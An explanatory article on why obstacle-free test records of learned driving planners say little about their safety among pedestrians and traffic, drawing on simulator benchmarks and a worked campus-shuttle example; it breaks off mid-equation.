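# Safety assurance for learned driving planners when obstacles are added to an environment validated without them

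## What a learned driving planner is and what an obstacle-free test shows

A driving planner is the part of an automated vehicle that chooses its path and speed. A learned planner makes these choices using a model trained on data, while a rule-based planner follows rules that engineers write by hand. Safety assurance means gathering evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the roads it will use. This becomes difficult when developers have tested a learned planner only on empty roads and an operator then wants to run it among pedestrians, parked cars and traffic.

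### What goes into a planner and what comes out

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. Localisation works out where the vehicle is, usually against a detailed map. Perception identifies objects and drivable road, and prediction forecasts where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds. The planner then produces a trajectory, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and braking.

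A learned planner may handle only the planning step in this chain, or it may cover everything from sensor data to driving command, which engineers call end-to-end driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), lists the usual inputs to end-to-end systems as camera images, lidar, radar, the vehicle's own motion, maps, and route commands such as "turn left". Some systems output steering and throttle directly. Most recent research systems output a trajectory or a short series of waypoints, partly because an engineer can check those for collisions before the vehicle follows them. UniAD, a much-studied end-to-end model, plans three seconds ahead with six waypoints spaced half a second apart.

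The learned function inside the planner is called the policy. It maps the observed situation s to the vehicle's next action a, written a = π(s). A policy need not contain anything that corresponds to the rule "stop for a pedestrian". Whether the vehicle stops depends on numerical weights set during training, and nobody can tell by inspecting those weights whether it will.

A rule-based planner represents obstacles explicitly. Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, built sixteen textbook planners, each with two stages. The first stage finds a path. One method, hybrid A\*, searches over positions and headings, uses only arcs that the car can steer, and rejects any path on which the car's outline would touch an obstacle. The second stage chooses the speed and how far to depart from the path. It compares the car's planned position at each moment with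 the forecast position of every other road user at that moment.

Look then replaced UniAD's own planner with these planners, kept UniAD's perception unchanged, and ran both versions in a photorealistic simulator. With a standing car in the scene, UniAD's learned planner hit it in 31 of 80 scenarios and the best textbook planner hit it in 13. Both planners used the same perception, so the difference comes from the planning. Thirteen collisions in 80 is still a poor result, and seven of the sixteen textbook planners had a lower overall driving score than the learned one. Hand-written rules are also limited because traffic produces more rare situations than engineers can write rules for, which Nebot and Berrio Perez call the long-tail problem. Many current planners combine a learned policy with some hand-written rules.

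### Two ways of training a policy

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes imitation learning as collecting pairs of states and actions from expert drivers and modelling the relation between them. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, adjusts the policy to minimise the average of ‖π(s) − a‖², where π(s) is the policy's output in situation s and a is what the human did. If the human steered two degrees left and the policy outputs five, training adjusts the weights to reduce the three-degree difference. Other versions are direct policy learning, in which the expert also labels situations that the policy itself got into, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which developers infer the goals behind the expert's driving.

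Guan and colleagues find that imitation remains the dominant method because human driving logs are plentiful. They also describe its best-known fault. The logs cover the situations the expert driver got into, so a policy that drifts slightly off the expert's line reaches situations the logs barely cover, where it errs further.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy through trial and reward instead of recorded human driving. The policy acts, the environment (nearly always a simulator at first) advances one step, and a formula written by the developers calculates a reward. Progress along the lane might earn a small positive reward, while leaving the lane or hitting something incurs a large penalty. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) lists lane changing, car following and overtaking among the tasks to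 which researchers have applied reinforcement learning. On an empty training road, the policy never incurs the collision penalty, so the size of that penalty has no effect on training.

Many developers train a planner first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe an imitation phase that produces a policy that drives like a competent human in common situations. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on rare and dangerous cases, many of them synthetic.

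### Terms used in testing

An obstacle is anything the vehicle must not hit. It may be stationary, like debris or a parked car, move independently of the vehicle, like a cyclist on a steady course, or react to the vehicle, like a pedestrian who steps out because the vehicle has slowed down. For driverless valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) distinguishes permanent objects, which cannot move, from static objects, which can move but are standing still. A parked car is static in this sense because its driver may come back.

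The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions for which developers designed the system, including roads, speeds, weather and other road users. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives an example ODD: motorways only, no pedestrians, and at most 60 km/h. It writes the second condition as a variable, "presence of pedestrian", that must equal "false". If a pedestrian is present, the system is outside its ODD, even if the road, vehicle and speed are unchanged.

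An open-loop test compares the planner's output with recorded driving, and the output does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the vehicle, so its output changes the situations it faces later. nuPlan, a large planning benchmark described in *Sequence of Expert* (2025), offers an open-loop mode and two closed-loop modes. In the non-reactive closed-loop mode, other road users replay their recorded movements whatever the vehicle does. In the reactive mode, they respond to the vehicle.

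*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

### Why developers begin on empty roads

Testing on an empty road is cheap because nobody has to schedule other vehicles or build moving dummies, and a bad policy can do little harm on a closed road with no one on it. Faults are also easier to isolate. When a vehicle weaves on an empty road, the cause lies in its steering, localisation or speed control, whereas in traffic an engineer must first work out whether the vehicle was responding to something.

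*A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) follows the same order in five stages of driving in a simulator of miniature cars. The first stage is plain lane following on a small loop, and the second is the same task on a larger loop. The third adds crossing pedestrians, the fourth replaces them with a stop sign, and the fifth includes both. The last two stages are more demanding because the policy has to stop and then resume driving.

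*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses measurements that suit the task. Each policy drives ten lane-following runs per map without obstacles, which measure the vehicle's average distance from the lane's centreline and how smoothly it turns. Ten further runs per map, with obstacles in two arrangements, test avoidance. Because the two tasks have separate results, poor avoidance is visible even when a policy follows the lane well.

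Learned planners can perform very well in obstacle-free tests. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an imitation-trained policy drove alone on the roads of CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It kept its lane and took turns for hours without a collision or human intervention, including on routes absent from its training data. The test was closed-loop and no safety controller backed up the policy, so the steering skill was the policy's own. The paper acknowledges that the test did not show how the policy would handle traffic, pedestrians or traffic rules, because none were present.

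### The campus shuttle and its record

The same limit applies on real roads, for example to a hypothetical campus shuttle that carries passengers on a fixed route at no more than 30 km/h. A learned policy chooses its path and speed. The shuttle brakes at 4 m/s², starting 0.5 s after braking becomes necessary. It has driven 10,000 km on empty roads without a failure, which took at least 333 hours given its top speed. The university now wants it to share those roads with pedestrians, parked cars and ordinary traffic.

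At 30 km/h the shuttle covers 8.33 m each second, so it travels 4.17 m in the half second before the brakes act. Braking then takes v²/2a = 8.33²/(2 × 4) = 8.68 m. The total stopping distance is about 12.85 m, roughly the length of a city bus. The braking rate is realistic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets 4.0 m/s² as the most a vehicle should aim for when it brings itself to a safe stop after a problem. For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, it sets a gentler everyday limit of 2.4 m/s², though emergencies may justify more. At 2.4 m/s² the shuttle would need about 18.6 m to stop.

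The 10,000 km are good evidence for several things:

- **Lane keeping:** the policy holds its lane on these bends, junctions and surfaces.
- **Tracking accuracy:** the vehicle follows the planned path closely, and localisation is good enough to let it.
- **Stability:** small steering errors die out and do not grow into weaving.
- **Comfort:** acceleration, braking and turning stay within what passengers tolerate.
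- **Hardware reliability:** sensors, computers, steering and brakes have lasted through several hundred hours of use.

The 2022 regulation divides the driving task into six subtasks: steering, control of speed, monitoring of objects and events, response to them, planning of manoeuvres, and signalling to others. Driving on an empty road constantly requires the first two but hardly requires the other four. The shuttle's brakes have worked at bends and scheduled stops, but the policy has never had to brake for something that was not on the route plan, so its record could look the same if its pedestrian detection had been switched off throughout.

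The 2026 rules for valet parking cover driverless vehicles with the same 30 km/h maximum speed as the campus shuttle, although they do not govern the shuttle itself. Most of the tests they list involve things the shuttle has never done.

| What the shuttle has never had to do | How the European Commission's valet-parking tests check it |
|---|---|
| Detect an obstacle | Testers place objects that are hard for the sensors, such as ones with weak contrast or reflective surfaces, in the vehicle's path |
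| Yield | Another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time |
| Stop | The smallest road user that the system can detect stands in the path, in places that include the far side of a curve |
| Go round an obstacle | No direct test; in the nearest one, an object stands close beside the path and the vehicle must adapt its speed |
| Restart | Testers remove the object, and the vehicle must continue once its path is free |

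Deciding how much the old record should count in the new setting is partly a statistical problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) treats each environment as a probability distribution over scenarios, with its own chance of failure per scenario. Scenarios with an obstacle in the path had zero probability in the shuttle's old environment, so the record provides no upper limit on how often the shuttle would fail in them.

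The method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues lets an assessor count old evidence when there is good reason to think the new environment is no worse. In their worked example, the assessor is 90% confident of that, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment then replace about 120 in the new one. The university cannot use this argument for collisions, because pedestrians and traffic make the campus harder to drive. It has a better case for reusing the evidence on lane keeping and hardware, as long as the vehicle stays the same. The method also treats retraining as a change of context, so if the developers retrain the policy to cope with obstacles, the 10,000 km will be evidence about an earlier policy.

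## How performance falls when obstacles are added

Several research groups have measured how policies that drive well on clear roads perform when something is in their way. The oldest experiment is the closest to the campus shuttle's case, because its first policies were trained only on clear roads. In the later experiments, training had included traffic or obstacles, and performance still fell.

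### Lane-following policies meet their first obstacle

In *ADAPS*, Li, Wolinski and Lin (2019) compared two kinds of policy in a driving simulator. One was a single neural network, of a design many groups had already tested, which turned camera images into a steering angle. In the other, which was their own, a detection network judged the road ahead safe or dangerous, then activated either a lane-following network or an avoidance network. Both policies used one front camera and controlled only the steering, so they could not stop for an obstacle and had to steer round it.

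Both policies first learned only lane following, and each finished all 50 test laps without leaving its lane. Li and colleagues then put a stationary obstacle in the vehicle's lane and ran each policy 50 times, varying the obstacle's position along a three-metre line across the lane. Neither policy succeeded in any run, where success meant avoiding the obstacle and then returning to lane following.

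Li and colleagues then used the crash for training. A second simulator reconstructed it, found the last moment at which the vehicle could still have avoided the obstacle, and computed safe paths starting at or before that moment. The team placed the simulated car along and around these paths and recorded what its camera would have captured, with the correct response for each image. One crash on the straight road gave 74 safe paths and about 67,000 images for the detection and avoidance networks. The team later did the same with one crash on a curve.

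| Policy | Training data | No obstacle, straight or curved road | Obstacle on straight road | Obstacle on curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | Lane following only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Single network | Plus one straight-road crash | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Single network | Plus one crash on a curve | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three networks | Lane following only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Three networks | Plus one straight-road crash | 100% | 100% | 0% |
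| Three networks | Plus one crash on a curve | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All six policies have the same result in the obstacle-free column, so an engineer who had only those results could not tell the best policy from the worst. The fifth row shows that retraining can fix a failure on one kind of road without fixing it on another. After learning from the straight-road crash, the three-network policy avoided the obstacle every time on a straight road but hit it every time on a curve.

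The single network never learned to avoid anything, even with data from both crashes. It had no part that classified the road as dangerous, so Li and colleagues could use the crash data only to adjust its steering. The comparison deserves some caution because they designed the winning policy and the training method together. The 50 runs also differed only in where one obstacle stood, so the 100% scores are weak evidence about other obstacles. The experiment is old, and current driving networks are far larger, but it remains useful because its starting point, a policy that has followed lanes perfectly and never met an obstacle, closely resembles the shuttle's.

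### Traffic costs more than a new town

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) included traffic in the training data from the start and still found a large loss in performance. Their policies learned by behaviour cloning from an automated expert that had perfect knowledge of the simulated town. In the training episodes, the town held 30 to 70 other vehicles and 50 to 100 pedestrians. The expert slowed for pedestrians less than 15 metres ahead and stopped for those within five metres. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads, not much faster than the shuttle.

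The NoCrash benchmark tests learned driving policies in the CARLA simulator. The vehicle drives between the same 25 pairs of start and goal points in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. It succeeds only if it reaches the goal in time without a collision above a set force. In CARLA's original benchmark, an episode continued after a crash and still counted as a success if the vehicle eventually arrived. In a new town and new weather, the best policy scored 90% on the original benchmark's task with traffic and 56% on NoCrash in regular traffic, though NoCrash's traffic may also have been heavier.

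The best policy's success rates under all four test conditions were:

| Test conditions | Empty town | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 83% | 42% |
| Training town, new weather | 96% | 77% | 47% |
| New town, training weather | 66% | 49% | 23% |
| New town and new weather | 90% | 56% | 24% |

On empty roads, performance fell by seven percentage points when the policies were moved to a new town with new weather. Adding dense traffic lowered it by 55 points in the familiar town and 66 in the new one. Codevilla and colleagues conclude that the policies cope much less well with many vehicles and pedestrians than with new surroundings. Good results for the shuttle on a second empty campus would therefore be weak evidence of how it would drive among people on the first.

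However, the seven-point figure is the most favourable one available. In the new town with the old weather, success on empty roads was only 66%, a loss of 31 points. The policy unexpectedly did better when the weather was new too, and Codevilla and colleagues note that earlier work had found the same oddity. The other four methods also lost between 26 and 56 points on empty roads when both town and weather changed. New surroundings alone can therefore lower success substantially, but dense traffic took a further 43 points from the best policy in the new town with the old weather. In the training conditions, dense traffic cut the other methods' success from between 79% and 92% to between 13% and 42%.

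Codevilla and colleagues also recorded how the episodes ended. In dense traffic in the training town, the best policy hit a pedestrian in 24% of episodes, another vehicle in 18% and something else in 13%. It ran out of time in about 1%. The 13% is surprising because the policy had hit fixed objects in only about 1% of episodes on the same town's empty roads, and those objects were no different in traffic. Traffic apparently made the policy worse at avoiding things it could avoid when alone. This weakens the case for applying the shuttle's lane-keeping record to busy roads, because a policy that keeps its lane on an empty road may not do so when reacting to other road users.

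More of the same training data did not help. A policy trained on 100 hours of driving did no better in dense traffic than one trained on ten, and in the new town and weather it did worse, scoring 13% compared with 25% for the ten-hour policy. Such scores also vary between training runs of the same model. NoCrash is also an old benchmark, and newer models drive far better in CARLA. A more recent benchmark set out to measure whether they have learned to deal with obstacles in general.

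### Familiar and unfamiliar obstacles

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair share a location, road layout and surrounding traffic. One contains a situation that CARLA already offers for training, and the other changes a single thing about that situation. The changes fall into 17 classes. For example, a crossing pedestrian becomes an animal, or a parked car stands at an odd angle. The benchmark's rules forbid developers to train on the changed situations.

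Most of the pairs compare familiar situations with unfamiliar ones, and the familiar route often has its own obstacle. Only three of the 17 classes put something in the vehicle's path on one route and leave the other clear. The overall scores therefore measure how well avoidance extends to new cases rather than how much performance falls when obstacles are added to an empty road.

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, each with three random seeds, and one rule-based expert.

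| Model | What it receives | Success on familiar routes | Success on unfamiliar routes | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 |
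| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 |
| Rule-based expert | Exact simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 |

All seven learned models did worse on the unfamiliar routes. On average, a model's score fell by 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points, from its score on familiar routes. PlanT 2.0, the strongest model on familiar routes, lost the most. Perception errors cannot explain its failures, because the simulator gives it the exact position of every object. In one test, Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign standing. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero. It had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones, and without them it drove into an obstruction even though it had the obstruction's position.

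The rule-based expert lost less than two points, but this is weaker evidence for hand-written rules than it appears, because the expert also had exact simulator data and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it specifically to handle the new situations. Its main purpose was to show that a vehicle could complete the routes. A rule-based planner that relies on a real perception system may do much worse, as Look's textbook planners did.

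The three classes with a clear twin come closest to the shuttle's problem. Gerstenecker and colleagues report results for these classes as a combined score out of 100, the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that accounts for infractions. The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which is zero if either is zero. They examined the four strongest learned models in detail.

In the first class, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road, and the vehicle must stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes them. On a campus, a delivery lorry turning across a narrow road would pose the same problem. PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5%. TransFuser++'s score fell least, by 26.7%, but the model still did not stop reliably. In one case it detected a vehicle across the road but planned to continue at full speed. CARLA's training situations include only obstacles that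 a vehicle can get past, so none of these models had been trained on examples of stopping and waiting for a road to clear.

In the second class, a large wall stands across the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road on it. All four models' scores fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo sometimes treated the photograph as more road. But the photograph cannot fully explain the failures, because one wall was plain brick and a score of zero means the models failed there too. TransFuser++ failed even though it also had lidar, whose distance readings a picture does not change.

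In the third class, a small group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead, as students often do on a campus between lectures. The vehicle must follow slowly or pass safely. SimLingo scored 98.5 on the clear routes and 19.7 with the pedestrians, and it collided in 87% of the runs. It planned to slow down, but the text explanation it produces while driving often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

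Failures of this kind also occur outside CARLA. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a model in a simulator built from recordings of real drives. The model detected obstacles but braked too little, and it crashed in 13 of 18 previously clean scenes once a stopped vehicle was added to its lane.

Scores on Fail2Drive have risen since its release in April 2026. The camera-only model in *AlignDrive* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) succeeded on 80% of familiar routes and 62% of unfamiliar ones. Both rates are higher than SimLingo's, but the proportional fall is still 22.5%, almost exactly the average of the first seven models. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) trained SimLingo further on situations caused by its own mistakes, and its success rate on unfamiliar routes rose from 55% to 66%.

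Other gains have come from adding components around a learned model. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks a model's planned path during driving and proposes another if the first is unsafe. Most of the routes that went from failure to success with this system had previously ended in collisions, and it nearly eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added separate driving skills and a safety filter to a model called AutoMoT without retraining it, which also raised its success rate on Fail2Drive. But they had used Fail2Drive to refine the added components, so part of that gain may come from tuning the components to that test. On Longest6, a fairer test because they kept its 36 routes out of development, AutoMoT's driving score rose from 25 to 52.

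### Where avoidance does carry over

Learned policies can sometimes avoid kinds of obstacles that were absent from their training. Müller and Koltun (2020), in *OpenBot*, built small wheeled robots that used a smartphone as camera and computer, and trained a policy to drive them along office corridors. The main training set was about 30 minutes of human driving, part of it with office chairs in the way. In testing, the policy also avoided potted plants and walking people, although its training had included no moving obstacles.

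This experiment is also old, but unlike the benchmarks above, it used real robots. Müller and Koltun suggest that the policy's small network and low-resolution images kept it from memorising what a chair looks like. The policy also processed each image separately, so it treated a person in the corridor as an obstacle, like a chair. PlanT 2.0 did nearly the opposite, tying its response to one kind of object.

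The result is limited in scope. Müller and Koltun show the encounters with people in a video and give no success rate for them. They measured performance on ten-metre corridor segments, repeated three times, and the policy completed 89% without a collision. The robot weighs 0.7 kg and has a top speed of 1.5 m/s. The shuttle's top speed is about 5.6 times as high, so it needs about 31 times the distance to brake at the same rate, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Treating a pedestrian as a stationary object may be good enough at walking pace, but at 30 km/h the shuttle has to start braking before the pedestrian reaches its path.

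The OpenBot policy had trained with obstacles and extended its avoidance from chairs to people. A policy trained only on clear corridors would not have learned to avoid obstacles. The OpenBot result therefore does not contradict the 0% scores of Li and colleagues' lane-following policies.

Fail2Drive offers some support for this kind of transfer. When the right response to an unfamiliar object was to slow down or stop, the four strongest models lost only 7.2% of their combined score on average. They often braked for animals they had never seen, especially long-legged ones such as deer, which look more like pedestrians than pigs or crocodiles do. The average loss was about 34% when they had to steer round something unfamiliar, and about 54% when they needed a new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road. The models seem to extend responses covered in training to new objects fairly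 well, but they mostly fail to produce responses that training left out.

Performance also depends on the kind of encounter. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested an unmodified DiffusionDrive planner against other road users on a collision course. The planner handled most of the stationary ones, but crashed in half of the encounters from the side and more than half of the head-on ones. A planner that passes a test with parked cars may therefore still be unsafe around moving traffic.

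### What simulation and short routes leave out

Apart from the corridor robots, all of these vehicles drove in simulation. CARLA's images and physics are only partly realistic, so Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for safety on real roads. If a policy drives into a simulated wall, there is good reason for concern about real walls, but stopping for one is weaker evidence of safety because real roads are a harder test. The percentages should not be applied to the shuttle, which has different sensors, a different policy and a fixed route.

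The routes are also short. Those in Fail2Drive average 219 metres, and each tests a single situation so that the cause of a failure is clear. Researchers chose many of these situations because they expected them to be difficult. The scores therefore measure how often a policy copes with a certain kind of obstacle once it meets one, not how often a vehicle would meet one in ordinary service. A few hundred metres of driving also cannot reveal faults that develop slowly over a long shift.

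*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) points out that Fail2Drive measures whether performance drops between the two conditions in each pair, but does not locate the point at which behaviour changes. If the shuttle passes a parked car safely with a metre to spare and scrapes one that sticks out 30 centimetres further, tests at those two positions show only that a limit exists somewhere between them. The university would want to know the specific limit for its route.

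To estimate the shuttle's risk from a success rate, the university would need to know how often obstacles appear. Suppose the shuttle has to respond to one obstacle per kilometre, a modest guess for a busy campus, and does so correctly 99% of the time. That success rate is well above what any of the learned models achieved on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes. Over another 10,000 km, the shuttle would still fail about 100 times.

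## Why obstacle-free results do not transfer

### The risk that empty kilometres leave unmeasured

Suppose that a share p of the kilometres a vehicle drives contain an obstacle it must respond to. Let R0 be the chance of a failure in a kilometre without such an obstacle, and R1 the chance in a kilometre with one. The overall risk per kilometre is then:

R = (1 − p)R0 + pR1

Tests on empty roads measure only R0. If R0 were 0.0003, the shuttle would have had about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 km without a failure, so its record puts R0 below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. The record gives no useful limit on R1.

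If p is 0.05, one kilometre in twenty needs a response. In the worst case, R1 is 1 and R is 0.95 × 0.0003 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.05, roughly 170 times the limit on R0. The table shows how R depends on R1.

| Chance of failure in a kilometre with an obstacle (R1) | Upper limit on overall risk per kilometre (R) | Multiple of the empty-road limit | Failures expected in 10,000 km at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
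| 0.001 | 0.00034 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.00079 | 2.6 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.0053 | 18 | 53 |
| 1 | 0.0503 | 168 | 503 |

The shuttle's record is equally consistent with every row. More driving without obstacles would hardly help. After 100,000 km without a failure, the limit on R0 would fall to 0.00003, but the worst case for R would fall only from 0.0503 to 0.0500.

The calculation assumes that kilometres are independent, that the policy, vehicle and route stay the same, and that R0 is unchanged on clear stretches of a busy campus. The NoCrash results give some reason to doubt the last assumption, because traffic there made a policy hit fixed objects more often. An R1 of 1 is pessimistic because it means failing every time, but the lane-following policies of Li and colleagues did fail every time they met an obstacle.

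### A guarantee limited to what the expert met

Imitation learning has a well-known mathematical guarantee, and it has the same gap. Li and colleagues give a proof, adapted from earlier work, that a policy π trained to copy an expert π* satisfies:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + C_max T²ε

Here J is the expected total cost of driving for T decisions, and C_max is the largest possible cost of a single decision. The error ε is the policy's average loss in the situations the expert encountered, where any wrong action has a loss of at least 1.

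The T² arises because one mistake can lead to more. The chance that the policy has departed from the expert's actions by decision t is at most the sum of its error chances so far, roughly tε. After a departure, the vehicle may be somewhere the expert never went, so the proof uses the maximum cost, C_max, for every remaining decision. Summing over the drive gives at most C_max T²ε. If mistakes did not affect later situations, the total would be at most C_max Tε.

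Suppose the shuttle's policy makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. In one minute it makes 600 decisions (T = 600) and an average of 0.06 mistakes. If each mistake affected only one decision, the extra cost would be at most 0.06 C_max. The bound allows up to 600² × 0.0001 × C_max = 36 C_max, out of a possible 600 C_max.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to an inability to get back on track after a mistake. The term cannot be removed in general, since according to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the error grows at this rate in some problems with only three states. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with T, and longer demonstrations do not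 prevent this. These are worst cases, and the shuttle's steady lane keeping suggests that it recovers from small errors on empty roads.

The guarantee does not cover obstacles because ε is an average over the situations the expert met. If the expert drove only on empty roads, situations with an obstacle do not count toward that average. A policy that brakes for a pedestrian and one that accelerates could then have the same ε.

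If a share q of decisions involve an obstacle, the error ε becomes (1 − q)ε_clear + qε_obstacle. The empty-road tests measure only ε_clear. Suppose q is one in a thousand and the policy always responds wrongly to obstacles. The error then rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the bound for a one-minute drive rises from 36 C_max to about 396 C_max.

### Training gives no signal for avoidance

Behaviour cloning on logs without obstacles never corrects how the policy behaves near an obstacle, so that behaviour is a by-product of what the policy learned from other situations. The same is true of reinforcement learning on an empty road, where the collision penalty never applies.

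*The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) describes a driving agent whose developers fitted its preference model (its model of desirable driving) to expert data without obstacles. The agent could avoid obstacles when the developers gave it the obstacles' coordinates and added special evasion mechanisms. Without this help, it still drove reasonably well but avoided no obstacles. The developers then changed the preference model so that it distinguished scenes with obstacles from clear ones, but avoidance stayed at 0%.

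Training on ordinary traffic only partly fills the gap. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time. Developers also tend to select successful drives for training. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) trained the planner in *PlanT 2.0* only on successful drives, so it had no examples of how to respond to an imminent collision. It often kept driving normally, and after a crash it sometimes accelerated into another.

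The same gap affects world models, networks that generate video of what will happen next and that developers can use as simulators. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two of them on 100 real scenes that ended in a collision, starting between two seconds and half a second before impact. The models often generated a harmless future instead. In one, a van on a collision course vanished, and in others, the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. A policy trained inside such a model may rarely encounter the crashes it needs to learn from.

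Adding obstacles does not guarantee a useful training signal either. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted computer-generated pedestrians and cars into real camera images, directly in the vehicle's path. They used 300 of these scenes to test whether reinforcement learning could teach the ReCogDrive model to react. The method generates several plans for each scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so if all the plans score the same, the model learns nothing from that scene. Even with 32 plans per scene, only 26.3% of the scenes gave any signal, and only 1.3% would have reinforced a safe plan, because the model almost never planned to brake hard enough.

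### Shortcuts, and the case of Alpamayo-1.5

A policy may also have learned to drive from the wrong cues. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right action in the training data without being the reason for it. The vehicle's own speed is a common shortcut. On an empty road, the best speed for the next second is nearly always close to the current speed, so a policy can score well by continuing as before. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this driving "by inertia" instead of "by sight". The paper accepts that uneventful data makes the problem worse, but mainly blames network designs that mix the vehicle's speed into the visual features early on, which lets the planner plan without using the scene.

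In October 2026, Cercola and colleagues published the most thorough study of this fault. They examined Alpamayo-1.5, an open driving model from NVIDIA with about ten billion parameters. The model receives images from four cameras and the vehicle's motion history, writes a short explanation of what it should do, and then generates a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds.

The first tests used pairs of scenes in CARLA that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle stood in the lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. Any difference between the two plans was therefore due to the obstacle. For each scene, the researchers sampled six trajectories and checked whether the vehicle's outline would enter the space occupied by the obstacle. The outline entered that space in 58.1% of samples at six sites and in 65.0% at six others with a different layout and appearance.

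These tests were open-loop, so a real vehicle might still have corrected its plan as it got closer. To check this, the researchers placed a stopped car 40 metres ahead in simulations reconstructed from real drives and let the model replan repeatedly. Across 24 pairs of runs, adding the car raised front collisions from about one in four runs to about four in five. This includes the crashes mentioned earlier in 13 of 18 previously clean scenes. When the stopped car was 8 to 24 metres ahead, braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would have been enough to avoid hitting it, which is less than the 2.4 m/s² everyday limit for vehicles with standing passengers.

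A car inserted into a reconstructed scene may look artificial, so another test used cars that were already there. In 38 scenes, the car ahead either continued as recorded or stopped at a point on its recorded path. The model never hit the car when it continued, but hit it in 42.1% of the scenes when it stopped. In 24 of the 38 scenes, braking was the only way to avoid a collision. The model slowed by about 2 m/s in these scenes compared with its normal run, and still hit the car in 13 of them.

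To test whether the model's internal visual features registered the obstacles, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on them. The classifier separated scenes with an obstacle from the same scenes without one with an AUC of 0.998. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random scene with an obstacle above a random scene without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Although the features contained this information, the model's plans entered the obstacle's space in every scene where it stood 8 to 12 metres away. At 8 metres, most plans braked almost to a stop, but too late.

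The model's written explanations also had little effect on the distance it planned to drive. When the researchers turned a car stopped eight metres ahead so that it stood across the lane instead of along it, the share of explanations calling for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

The researchers then removed one input at a time in 120 real clips. Removing the history of the vehicle's motion changed its planned forward movement roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. In 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense pedestrian traffic, the ratio was about twelve. In a further 273 real situations with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance correlated with the vehicle's speed (0.645) but barely with the distance to the object (0.009). This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the objects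 were cars parked at the kerb, which the vehicle had no need to brake for.

**The guidance experiment.** The model might also have been incapable of producing a safe stop. To test this, the researchers left its weights alone and changed only how it generates a trajectory. Alpamayo-1.5 starts from random noise x and refines it in steps, each of which moves x in a direction v computed by the network. The researchers added a correction to each step:

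x_next = x + Δt·v(x) − η∇E(x)

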